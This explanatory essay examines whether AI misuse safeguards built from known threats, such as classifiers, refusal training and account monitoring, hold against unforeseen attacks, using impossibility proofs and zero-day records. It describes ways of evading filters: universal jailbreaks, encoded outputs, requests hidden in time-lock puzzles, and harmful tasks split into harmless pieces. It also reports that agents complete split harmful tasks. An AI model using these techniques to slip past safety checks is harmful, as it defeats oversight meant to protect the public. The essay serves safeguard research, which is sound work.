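# Can defenses built on known threats protect against unforeseen misuse of AI?

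## Safeguards, safety cases and three meanings of "unforeseen"

A misuse safeguard is any measure that makes an AI system harder to use for harm. Companies that offer large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train their models to refuse certain requests, run separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers, look for suspicious patterns of use, and close the accounts of people who keep trying to misuse the models. Almost all of this work starts from known threats, either a list of harms to prevent or a collection of past attacks. Specialists disagree on how far these safeguards protect against attacks and harms that nobody listed, and the disagreement matters more as models improve. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company's model Claude Fable 5 could give bioweapon developers capabilities they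 could not find anywhere else.

An attack can be new in its misuse category or its attack technique. The misuse category is the kind of harm a person pursues with the system, such as building a pathogen or extorting a company. The attack technique is the method used to get past the safeguard, whatever the harm.

Planning a defense begins with a threat model, a statement of who might attack, with what resources, by what route and to what end. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes attackers with a basic scientific education who want a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and need an AI system's guidance on dozens of questions over weeks or months. Uplift is the extra harm an attacker can do with the system, compared with doing without it, and it depends on what else is available at the time. A 2026 Anthropic proposal for rating the severity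 of attacks gives the example of Log4Shell, a grave flaw in widely used software. A model that found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have given attackers a great deal of uplift, but a model that finds it today gives them none because every scanner already detects it.

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. It is universal if it works across a whole class of harmful requests, such as nearly every question about making a chemical weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) concentrated on universal jailbreaks because a novice needs help with many steps and cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, so a jailbreak that works on a single question is of little use to them.

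A developer can write a safety case to show that its safeguards are good enough. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows the UK Ministry of Defence in defining a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A safety case breaks one broad claim into smaller ones that can be tested against evidence.

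### One request and the safeguards in its way

Suppose someone with no laboratory training wants to grow a dangerous pathogen and asks a chatbot how. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, list the safeguards they would expect a leading developer to use to hinder this person. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model the company released in September 2026, describes a working system with much the same design.

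Months before the request arrives, the developer has used many examples of harmful requests to teach the model to decline them, a process called refusal training. OpenAI based its biological examples, some real and some synthetic, on threat scenarios it had selected to cover a broad range of dangerous agents and laboratory procedures. Developers also train models on known jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, regards this as a baseline defense and warns that it may fail against some novel attacks.

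An input classifier then checks the request. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. Sharma and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, built theirs from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content. Its section on chemical weapons permits listing common medications but not acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model wrote example questions and answers to span the list. The researchers translated and paraphrased these, wrapped them in jailbreaks, and had a model compose further attacks from descriptions of known techniques. The classifier therefore depends on both a list of harms and a list of techniques. Newer systems keep this approach. Anthropic, for example, checks every request to Claude Fable 5.2 against named categories of use.

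If the request gets through, an output classifier checks the answer while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off mid-sentence. Some answers look harmless on their own, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, switched to a classifier that reads the question and answer together. They also added probes, which are small detectors that need little compute and work on the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. OpenAI's monitor has two stages. Fast classifiers decide whether a conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model works out which part of OpenAI's threat taxonomy the answer falls under, if any, and blocks the answer if the taxonomy rates it as high risk. An answer on any other subject should never reach the slower model, however harmful it may be.

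Some checks come after real-time detection. Anthropic's 2025 plan included classifiers that look for jailbreaks after the fact and can use more computation because no user is waiting for a reply. It also included rewards of up to $26,000 for outsiders who report a universal jailbreak, and contracts with firms that watch forums and black markets. The Frontier Model Forum notes that stored logs let developers find patterns that real-time detection missed. These later checks probably have the best chance of finding something nobody had thought of, since a person reading logs can notice what is merely odd. But Anthropic aimed the rewards, and much of the outside firms' work, at a concern it already had, universal jailbreaks for weapons of mass destruction.

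The last resort is to act against the account. Under Clymer and colleagues' scheme, a user who keeps making suspicious requests faces a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in egregious cases a report to the authorities. Identity checks make it hard to return under another name. These measures all depend on flags from the earlier layers, so a user whose requests never trigger a classifier keeps a clean record.

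The lists do grow. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that updates its models with newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. Anthropic explained in May 2025 that it can fix a vulnerability by generating synthetic jailbreaks similar to the one it found and training a new classifier on them. Such updates help against repeat uses of an attack but not the first use. Outsiders also have little evidence on the layers that might catch a first use. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds that current evaluations largely concern model-level safeguards and leave gaps on access controls and monitoring after release.

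### What "unforeseen" can mean

An attack may use a new technique to cause a known harm. Customs officers who have always searched suitcases, for example, may miss the usual drug when it is hidden inside a surfboard. The AI counterpart is a request about a pathogen, disguised in a way that no one has tried before. Something close to this happened to Anthropic's classifiers. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version, and none of them found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 estimated hours. Cunningham and colleagues then tested that generation of classifiers further and identified two classes of attack that could evade it, though the harms in question had not changed.

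Or the misuse category may be on nobody's list. A museum that searches bags at the exit for stolen objects has no procedure for a visitor who comes to damage one. AI examples are hard to give because naming a harm puts it on a list. But suppose someone set thousands of AI agents to book every free appointment at a city's clinics and cancel at the last minute. Each request would look like ordinary help with a booking. Anthropic expressly excludes purchase automation, perhaps the most similar activity, from the scope of Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. A more realistic case is a harm closely related to a listed one. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 safeguards report that its protection was lower against approaches to weapons of mass destruction other than the ones it had focused on.

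Other harms were considered and dismissed until a more capable model made them practical. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI already had a threshold for this and delayed parts of the release while it strengthened its safeguards, so the change was about as orderly as it could be.

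Developers do not always have a threshold ready. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) drew attention to Claude Fable 5's new restriction on helping to build frontier AI models. Anthropic said it introduced the restriction because recent models had become able to speed up their own development. More capable models could also undermine a judgement Anthropic made in 2025. The company provisionally left out of its main analysis any threat that did not involve weeks or months of contact with the AI, because a novice would most likely need sustained advice, though it said it had no confident view on the matter. A model that could give a complete, workable plan in one sitting would weaken the case for that exclusion.

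A defense can do well against one of these and badly against another. A disguised request for pathogen instructions helps the attacker only if it produces those instructions, so a classifier trained on many of them has a fair chance of catching them in a new disguise, at least where the content remains legible. An unlisted category of harm has no such element in common with the training examples, so nothing in the training would make the classifier react. Part of the training makes a reaction less likely, because developers also teach classifiers what to leave alone. So does the effort to avoid blocking legitimate users. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, while the later system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged only 0.05% of it. This is a real improvement for users, but it also means that the classifier blocks fewer things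 by accident, which is more or less the only way it would block a harm outside its list.

Testing has the same gap. In the evaluation that Clymer and colleagues describe, experts write a set of harmful requests, and a red team, whose job is to break the safeguard, then tries to get the model to answer them. Because the experts have already chosen the requests, the red team can reveal techniques the developer didn't foresee, but not new categories of misuse.

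When a harm first becomes practical, the main difficulty may be noticing that the classifier needs updating, rather than updating it. Sharma and colleagues designed theirs so that a developer can add an entry to the constitution, generate new examples and retrain. Noticing that an entry is needed depends on tests of what the model can do, and on a willingness to reopen decisions that made sense for a weaker model.

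### Two expectations about new attacks

Some people who work on safeguards expect new attacks mostly to resemble old ones, because attackers borrow from each other, adapt what worked before, and all have to extract the same harmful content. If so, a defender who trains on enough varied examples should cover much of what comes next. There is evidence for this. The improved classifiers of Sharma and colleagues helped a model refuse over 95% of jailbreak attempts that had been kept out of training to stand in for unforeseen attacks; without the classifiers, the model refused 14%. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, even without its outer safeguards, held up better than earlier models against automated attackers that changed their approach during a conversation and were "quite different from the attackers used for training". Elaborate disguises also worsen the answers an attacker gets. When Cunningham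 and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a test of hard science questions, it scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under another.

Others expect attackers to find weaknesses that defenders missed. Stephen Casper (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, argued that a language model has far too many possible inputs to check, so there will always be failures that developers did not foresee. Casper's example was Cygnet, a model considered exceptionally robust in 2024, which red teamers broke within about a day of its release. Attacks on the best defenses have since become much harder, but some still succeed. In a later public challenge against Anthropic's classifiers, 339 people got past the first question and only four got answers to all eight, after about 50 hours of work on average. Cunningham and colleagues, who build such defenses, write that adversaries typically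 develop new attacks on defenses that used to work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* likewise treats new methods of evasion after release as certain.

The two camps are partly talking about different attackers. A held-out attack is new to the defense, but usually nobody built it to beat that defense. Someone who studies the defense can discard every attempt that fails and keep the rare one that resembles no earlier attack. Even if most new attacks resemble old ones, that is little reassurance when anyone can use a single universal jailbreak once it is public. How much this matters depends on how hard such a jailbreak is to find and how much of the model's ability survives it. Cunningham and colleagues treat their own figures on surviving ability as a warning. One jailbreak damaged the model's answers much less than the other, so they think attackers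 can probably find another that does even less damage.

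## Proofs: what theory says about blocking attacks no one has seen

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have proved, under various assumptions, that no filter can recognize every harmful program or text without mistakes. These proofs don't show how often real attackers get through. A smaller body of work proves that some defenses will work against attacks that stay within known limits.

### A detector that contradicts itself

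The oldest of these proofs is about computer viruses. Fred Cohen wrote it in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) and published it in a journal as part of *Computer Viruses* (1987). He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, possibly changed.

No detector can correctly sort every program into "virus" or "not a virus". An attacker can write a program that runs the detector on itself, does nothing if the answer is "virus", and infects another program if the answer is "not a virus". Either way, the detector is wrong. This argument assumes only that the detector gives an answer for every program and that the attacker can run a copy of it, so it holds no matter how many viruses the detector's maker has studied.

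Cohen concluded that a detector exists for any particular virus, but that no detector catches every virus. Cohen also considered detectors that accept some errors, for instance by raising an alarm when a rare behaviour passes a threshold, but an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it. The only policy Cohen could call provably safe was isolation, which most users would not accept. People reasonably went on building virus detectors anyway, since "impossible doesn't mean hopeless", as Evans (2017) put it in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*.

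The difficulty extends to threats that defenders already know. Cohen proved that no program can always tell whether two variants of a virus do the same thing. A review of such results by Selcuk, Orhan and Batur lists matching malicious software against known templates among the problems that no algorithm can solve in general. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents, which carry out tasks by running code and using other tools. For any dangerous program, infinitely many others behave identically, so no finite blacklist can stop them all. Even a defender with a complete list of harms would therefore have no general way to recognise each one in every form it could take.

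### Filtering by meaning

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) extended the argument to language models using Rice's theorem, a result from 1953. Under the theorem, no algorithm can tell for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Chatbots can write programs, so a filter that tries to block harmful ones based on what they do will sometimes be wrong.

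Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, because it assumes unlimited memory and real models give answers of limited length. A lookup table could in principle list every possible answer and mark the harmful ones, but that is little help in practice. Franco and Gershenson found that checking an agent's safety becomes possible when its memory and running time have fixed limits, but the task belongs to a class of problems, called PSPACE-complete, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

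Glukhov and colleagues therefore proved another result, which holds for answers of limited length. They assume that a model can rewrite its answer using any reversible rule a user supplies, such as a code, and that the filter has no access to the rule. Someone who can decode an encoded recipe for a weapon can do as much harm with it as with the plain one. Any innocent-looking text could be a forbidden text encoded with some rule. A filter that reads only the answer cannot rule this out, so it must either block everything or allow everything.

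The proof depends heavily on those assumptions. Models make mistakes when they follow complicated rules, and the lower science scores that Cunningham and colleagues measured under jailbreaks suggest that disguises can make a model's answers worse. The proof also doesn't cover filters that read the user's request along with the answer, and Glukhov and colleagues did not consider methods that examine the model's internal workings. Anthropic's newer classifiers use both approaches.

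### Harmful tasks split into harmless pieces

Another argument from Glukhov and colleagues is harder to answer. A user can request the components of something forbidden in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards. Ransomware, for example, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, consists largely of functions that could be harmless on their own. A filter that judges one conversation at a time may interpret every request correctly and still find nothing to block. Defenders therefore can't count on a disguised request eventually producing harmful content that a classifier can read, because the assembled result may exist only on the user's own computer.

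The user needs to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues point out that splitting a text into single letters would be useless, since anyone who could put the letters in order would already know the text. The novices in Anthropic's threat model would often lack this knowledge, although an AI model might supply it too.

Recent tests suggest that agents are highly vulnerable to harmful tasks split into harmless-looking steps. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) compared how seven agents handled harmful tasks given whole and split this way. All seven refused less often and completed more of the harmful tasks when they were split, with refusal rates of only 1.84% to 6.19%. Franco and Gershenson cite similar work by Kothamasu and colleagues, in which models refused 88.3% to 96.4% of whole tasks but 5.5% to 16.6% of split ones. These refusal rates don't show how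 much a developer could catch by reviewing all of an account's requests. Such monitoring seems the natural response, and Glukhov and colleagues recommend user monitoring and access controls for much the same reason.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

Developers usually want a filter that uses much less compute than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this gap can make the filter fail, at least for some models.

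The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way to lock a message quickly so that opening it takes a long time. The maker multiplies two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks another number, *r*. The key is the remainder after squaring *r* repeatedly, *t* times, and dividing the result by *n*, or r^(2^t) mod *n*. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't speed this up. The maker, who knows the primes, can replace the enormous exponent 2^t with its remainder on division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) and get the key almost at once.

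In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle and hides the puzzle in the random choices used to compose an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has enough time to recover the puzzle, open it and follow the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot open the puzzle or even distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide among, and that the filter has no access to the model's internal workings.

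The proof's weak point in practice is that Ball and colleagues designed its model specifically to look for hidden puzzles and act on them, behaviour they concede may be "contrived". They also proved versions that defeat far more powerful filters, but in these the model has to cooperate with the attacker. They defend their approach by arguing that an outsider who cannot inspect models needs a filter that works on all of them, so one exception refutes a general guarantee. This is a good argument against relying on a third party's filter for a model that the third party cannot examine, but it is weaker when a developer filters its own model. Anthropic's probes, for instance, read the model's activations, so they can draw on computation the model has already done.

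The peer-reviewed version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), adds a small experiment. Meta's filter, Llama Guard 2, missed 34% of 1,097 jailbreak prompts. When the researchers disguised the prompts in ways inspired by the theorem, it missed 66% to 88%. Google's ShieldGemma missed 79% even without the disguises. The experiment shows that the gap between filter and model can matter in practice, but both filters are small and date from 2024, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest current defenses.

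Ball and colleagues prove a similar theorem for filters that check answers. It holds even when the filter runs for longer than the model, but only where harm is hard to recognise. They note that a filter would be trivial to build if anyone could easily tell whether an answer was harmful. Readable instructions for growing a pathogen are probably closer to that easy case.

### A bound on the damage from unforeseen attacks

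The positive results come mainly from research on image classifiers, which attackers can fool by altering a picture slightly. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) asked when training against known alterations also protects against others. Let *S* be the set of alterations the defender trains against and *T* the set the attacker can use. The attacker is foreseen if *T* lies inside *S*, and unforeseen if *T* contains everything in *S* and more.

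A classifier of this kind first turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and then chooses a label from them. Dai and colleagues define the variation, V(*T*), by taking each picture, finding the two alterations in *T* whose features lie furthest apart, and averaging that distance over all pictures. Write L(*S*) and L(*T*) for the classifier's average loss, a measure of its errors, when the attacker always picks the worst alteration in the set. Then

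L(*T*) ≤ L(*S*) + C × V(*T*),

where C is a constant that reflects how sharply the label scores and the loss can respond to a change in the features. In words, the extra loss from unforeseen attacks is at most a constant times the amount by which those attacks can move the features. If the features barely move, the attacker has little to work with.

The obvious problem is that nobody can calculate V(*T*) without knowing *T*. Dai and colleagues get partly round this with an "expansion function", *s*, which limits how much larger the unknown variation can be than the known one, so that V(*T*) ≤ s(V(*S*)). The bound becomes

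L(*T*) ≤ L(*S*) + C × s(V(*S*)).

A developer can lower the bound by training the model to keep its features steady under known attacks, without knowing which other attacks will come. But calculating the bound still requires the function *s*, which depends on *T* and sometimes does not exist. For example, if the defender trained against no alterations, V(*S*) is zero for every model and cannot be used to bound V(*T*). Dai and colleagues proved that *s* exists for simple linear models facing alterations of limited size. For neural networks, they had encouraging measurements but no proof, and they warn that the bound can be quite loose. In their experiments, training for steady features helped against held-out attacks, but the models still failed most of the time when the attacker could choose among all the attacks.

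Applying this to chatbots would be harder still. Researchers can measure how far an altered picture is from the original, but there is no agreed measure for all the ways of rephrasing a request. The bound also assumes that the correct label stays the same when the input changes. This is true of a new attack technique, because a request for a pathogen should get the same label however it is disguised, but not of a new misuse category, where the defender's labels are wrong.

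### Guarantees inside a defined set

Certified robustness gives a stronger guarantee against a narrower set of attacks. A certificate is a proof that no alteration in a defined set can change the classifier's output. It might cover every picture that differs from the original by at most a fixed amount at each pixel, including billions that nobody has generated. In Dai and colleagues' terms, if the attacker's set *T* lies inside the defender's set *S*, then L(*T*) cannot exceed L(*S*), so whatever the defender has proved about *S* also holds against the attacker. An attacker who rotates the picture has probably left *S*, and the certificate no longer applies.

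Something similar is possible for agents. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, proved that a monitor can enforce a ban on a named set of actions without error, provided it observes every action and can stop each one in time. A bank could use such a monitor to prevent an agent from transferring money, whatever trick led the agent to try. The guarantee therefore covers attack techniques that nobody has thought of, but not actions that nobody thought to ban, or cases where every action is ordinary but the content is harmful, as when an agent writes a harmful file that someone else will use.

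### How much the impossibility results prove

Amer and colleagues also state the general limits most clearly. If a model can produce every possible text, an error-free filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts break the rule. If no such algorithm exists, every filter is wrong about infinitely many texts.

This result is less serious than it sounds, because the theorem counts texts without weighting them by how often they occur. Amer and colleagues show that for any pattern of use, some filter blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted answers as rarely as one likes. A finite collection of texts accounts for nearly all use, so the filter can allow the harmless texts in that collection and block everything else. But no general method can build such a filter for every collection. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will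 Always Have Holes* (2025), goes further than Ball and colleagues' theorem, which shows only that some models have holes that weak filters cannot close.

A low average error rate also gives little assurance, because attackers choose their requests deliberately. Suppose a fraction α of uses come from attackers, each of those uses gets a forbidden answer past the filter with probability σ, and each success does at least λ in damage. The expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, however well the filter handles ordinary traffic. If one use in a million came from an attacker, one attempt in a hundred succeeded, and each success did $10 billion of damage, the expected loss would be at least $100 per use.

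These numbers are illustrative. None of the theorems supplies real ones, so developers have to estimate σ from evidence about attackers. Amer and colleagues point out that even a σ of zero for one attacker would not prove that the filter blocks everything.

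## Field records: what zero-day attacks show about software defenses

Software security has a long record of attacks that defenders did not foresee, which can provide some of the numbers missing from the theorems. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, or an attack on such a flaw. Zero-day attacks use new methods of entry, but their aims are mostly familiar, such as spying, theft and extortion. The record therefore provides good evidence about new attack techniques but almost none about new categories of misuse.

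### How long attacks go unnoticed

Nobody can count unnoticed attacks as they happen. Bilge and Dumitras, who worked at the antivirus company Symantec, searched for past attacks in the company's records (*Before We Knew It*, 2012). Some Symantec customers had agreed to report every program file they downloaded, whether or not it looked suspicious. The company had collected 32 billion reports, covering about 300 million files on 11 million computers. The researchers listed publicly disclosed flaws in Windows software, identified the malicious files that Symantec had since linked to each flaw, and searched the old reports for those files. A file that had reached a customer's computer before the flaw became public was evidence of a zero-day attack.

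"Before We Knew It" found 18 software flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously connected with a zero-day attack. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, with a median of eight months and a range of 19 days to 30 months. These durations are best read as lower bounds, because the study's data began only in 2008 and would miss any earlier attacks.

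Attackers used most of the flaws sparingly, and 15 of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. Most users were therefore in the greatest danger once a flaw was public, when antivirus companies could at least write a defense against it. The few people attacked before that had almost no protection.

The method missed attacks delivered through websites, malicious files that changed with every copy, and many attacks hidden in documents. It also missed about eight zero-days a year that Symantec's analysts had reported, and it could not detect attacks on flaws that were still secret in 2012.

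Some software flaws stay secret because the people who find them don't disclose them. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) presented a RAND Corporation study of a private collection of more than 200 flaws and the exploits, or working attacks, written for them. Federal Times reported that the flaws dated from 2002 to 2016 and had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, and that the median time to build an exploit was 22 days. About a quarter of the flaws could be expected to last some 9.5 years, according to Threatpost's *Zero Days Have Staying Power*.

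RAND also estimated the collision rate, the share of flaws that someone else independently finds and discloses in a given period, at about 5.7% a year. The rate matters to governments deciding whether to report the flaws they find or keep them for spying. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to share them. The low rate also suggests that testers could fix many flaws and still miss the ones attackers hold.

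Ablon cautioned that the results apply only to similar collections. RAND compared one private collection with public disclosures, so it could not detect flaws that two parties had both found and kept secret. The true rate of rediscovery may therefore be higher.

The most recent yearly count, Google's *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), recorded 90 flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 before a patch was publicly available, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The yearly total has stayed between 60 and 100 since 2021, higher than in earlier years. It includes only attacks that somebody detected and disclosed, so a rise could mean more attacks or better detection.

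Changes in the targets are more informative. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 2025 total, a historic low, while business software and equipment reached a record 48%. Charrier and colleagues see the fall in browser attacks as a sign that browser makers' defenses are working, but also think attackers have become better at hiding. Devices at the edge of a company's network, such as routers, usually can't run the monitoring software that would reveal an intrusion, so the count probably understates attacks on them. Attackers can also still exploit a flaw for weeks before a patch exists. Extortionists did this with Oracle's business software from at least 9 August 2025, and Google found suspicious activity dating back to 10 July.

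### A detector tested on attacks newer than its rules

None of these figures measures how well a defense built from old attacks works against new ones. The closest direct measurement comes from intrusion detectors, which monitor network traffic for signs of an attack. Many rely on signatures, rules that describe patterns seen in known attacks. Textbook accounts say this approach fails against new attacks. *Understanding Modern Intrusion Detection Systems* (2017) calls it ineffective against zero-day attacks, and *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) lists "inability to detect unknown (zero-day) attacks" among its weaknesses.

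Holm (2014), in *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, noted that this claim was common but untested. Holm loaded Snort, a widely used detector, with an old official set of rules and ran 356 severe attacks against it. Boeder and Januchowski (2022), in *Zero-day DDoS Attack Detection*, date the rules to 14 November 2006. Of the attacks, 173 were old enough for the rule writers to have known about them, and 183 were newer than the rules.

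Specialists knew about the newer attacks by 2014, but Snort's rules stopped in 2006, before those attacks were known. Holm could therefore classify attacks as new by date, without judging how different they were from the old ones. The older attacks provided a baseline for how much Snort misses even when attacks aren't new.

Snort detected 54% of the older attacks and 17% of the newer ones, so the textbook claim was wrong, but not by much. Its detection rate was about two-thirds lower for the newer attacks, and it also missed nearly half of the older ones, which its makers could have studied.

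Holm then looked at how Snort had caught the new attacks. Some had tried to reach files or commands that the rules already treated as sensitive. Others contained a common kind of filler code or interfered with a login system. In each case, the attacker had found a new flaw but used something familiar elsewhere in the attack. There is much the same reason to expect a classifier to recognise pathogen instructions in a new disguise.

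Some of the rules that detected these attacks were prone to false alarms or easy to evade, so Holm gave a conservative estimate of 8.2%, or about one new attack in twelve. The gap between 17% and 8.2% matters when applying the result to deliberate misuse. Most of the attackers in the sample presumably had no reason to study those rules, whereas someone trying to get past them could have avoided the patterns they detect.

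In *Zero day attack protection*, a message to a Snort mailing list, Esler (2013) said that the team that writes Snort's rules "quite often" came across new vulnerabilities that an existing rule already covered. The team called this "prior coverage". This is the product makers' impression and isn't backed by a count, but it is consistent with Holm's result.

New rules still take time to arrive. Gascon, Orfila and Blasco (2011) found that Snort's rules generally appeared within 100 days of a flaw's disclosure, usually after the software's maker had released a patch. A user who installed patches promptly would often have fixed the flaw before Snort had a rule for it.

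Holm's percentages come from one detector and one set of rules, and they are not a forecast for AI safeguards. A modern classifier learns from examples instead of matching fixed patterns, so it should recognise more variations. Holm's study design would transfer to AI more easily than the percentages. A developer could keep an old classifier unchanged and test it every few months on jailbreaks that people had discovered since it was trained.

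Such a test would avoid a common weakness in research on intrusion detectors. Boeder and Januchowski complain that most of the studies they surveyed trained and tested on a single dataset, holding out a few attacks to stand in for unknown ones. In a widely used 1998 dataset, the training data include an attack that overloads a web server with bloated requests, and the test data include another that does much the same. Boeder and Januchowski ask whether catching the second is "really considered zero-day detection".

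### New attacks on old flaws

Some zero-days closely resemble flaws that defenders have already seen. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days, examined the ones that attackers had used each year. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) found that six of the 24 detected in 2020 were closely related to publicly disclosed flaws. Stone (2022) reported a higher share for the first half of 2022, when at least nine of 18 were variants of flaws that developers had already patched, and four of those were variants of zero-days from 2021. The Record's *More than 40% of zero-days in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities* puts the total for the whole year at 41.

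The usual cause was an incomplete patch. Stone distinguishes between a correct patch, which makes it impossible to exploit the flaw, and a comprehensive one, which applies the fix everywhere it is needed. Many developers did neither and blocked only the route used in the sample attack, leaving other routes to the same flaw open. One iPhone fix checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small. In two other cases, a later change to the software undid a patch that had worked.

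Attackers exploited four very similar flaws in Internet Explorer in about two years. Google attributed all four attacks to the same group, which used the same method each time. One of Microsoft's patches did not stop even the sample attack it was supposed to block. Stone compared the attackers' work to "plug and play" because they could use a new flaw in an attack they had already built.

This supports the view, held by some people who work on AI safeguards, that new attacks mostly resemble old ones. If up to half of zero-days are related to known ones, defenders have a lot to gain from studying each attack closely and fixing its underlying cause. Stone recommends searching the rest of the software for similar flaws and checking each patch against the original problem, so that attackers have to start from scratch every time.

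But defenses can still miss a new attack that an expert later recognizes as similar to a known one. The makers of these products knew about the earlier flaws and had tried to fix them, yet the variants still worked. Holm's detector also missed most new attacks, although some of them probably resembled known ones. An AI developer that trains a classifier on a jailbreak and hundreds of paraphrases of it could be making the same mistake as a programmer who blocks only the sample attack.

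There are also two reasons to be careful with the percentages. First, investigators probably find it easier to spot an attack that looks like an old one, which would inflate the share of variants among detected zero-days. Second, attackers reuse old work because it is easier. Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, wrote that they "take the path of least resistance". If developers had patched every variant, some attackers would have given up, but others would have put more effort into something more original. Better patches would have made those attacks harder without necessarily preventing half of them.

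### Flagging whatever is unusual

Anomaly detection tries to avoid relying on past attacks at all. The defender records what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm when something departs from it. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detectors to Detect Intrusions in the Current Threat Landscape* (2020) states the underlying assumption that an attack causes observable deviations from expected behavior. Since the defender only has to describe normal activity, the method could in principle catch an attack that no one has imagined, even one in a new category of misuse.

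Boeder and Januchowski are sceptical of one impressive published result, partly because the data were so old. A system that learned from labelled attacks detected 97% of one type, with a false-alarm rate below 1%, on a dataset from 1999. When Boeder and Januchowski trained their own system only on traffic from 1998, it did poorly on attacks recorded in 2017.

Suppose a detector caught 99% of malicious requests and raised a false alarm on only 1% of harmless ones, and that one request in 100,000 was malicious. Out of ten million requests, 100 would be malicious, and the detector would catch 99 of them. It would also flag 1% of the other 9,999,900, which is 99,999 false alarms, so only about one alert in 1,000 would be real.

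The general formula is

share of alerts that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the fraction of requests that are malicious, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. When *p* is tiny, the result depends almost entirely on how *f* compares with *p*. Raising detection from 99% to 100% makes practically no difference to it, while cutting false alarms helps enormously:

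| False-alarm rate | False alarms in ten million requests | Malicious requests caught | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,999 | 99 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 99 | about 1 in 50 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 99 | about 1 in 2 |

The middle row uses the rate at which Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers flagged ordinary traffic. Those classifiers look for listed harms, however, and it would be hard for a detector that reacts to anything unusual to match that rate. Adding a second check can help. If it also caught 99% of malicious requests, wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, and made mistakes independent of the first detector's, about one in 11 of the remaining alerts would be real. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap, because if one detector misclassifies an odd request, another may well do the same.

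Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson explained in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why organisations seldom used anomaly detectors despite many years of research. Analysts have to spend time investigating every false alarm, and network traffic varies so much that harmless oddities turn up constantly. The detector flags unusual activity without explaining it, so the analyst still has to work out whether it is an attack. Researchers also lacked realistic data for training and testing. Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is better at finding things similar to what it has already seen than at finding something meaningfully new, which is a serious problem for anomaly detectors because their main attraction is the promise of detecting new attacks.

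Anomaly detection is probably even harder in chatbot traffic. Novelists, toxicologists and bored teenagers all send strange requests, most of which are harmless, and some harmful activity would look normal. In the earlier example of false clinic bookings, the only unusual sign might be the number of bookings from one group of accounts. Anomaly detection therefore looks more promising for patterns across accounts than for single messages, and there are fewer accounts than messages to investigate.

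Rarity can also be a reason for caution rather than an accusation. Bilge and Dumitras suggested placing less trust in a file that few other computers have. This would hinder an attacker who reuses a new exploit against a few targets, even if nobody recognised the exploit. Similarly, a chatbot provider might ask for identification, or have a slower model check again, when an account behaves unlike those of other users. An innocent user would be briefly delayed rather than banned.

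### Removing a whole class of flaw

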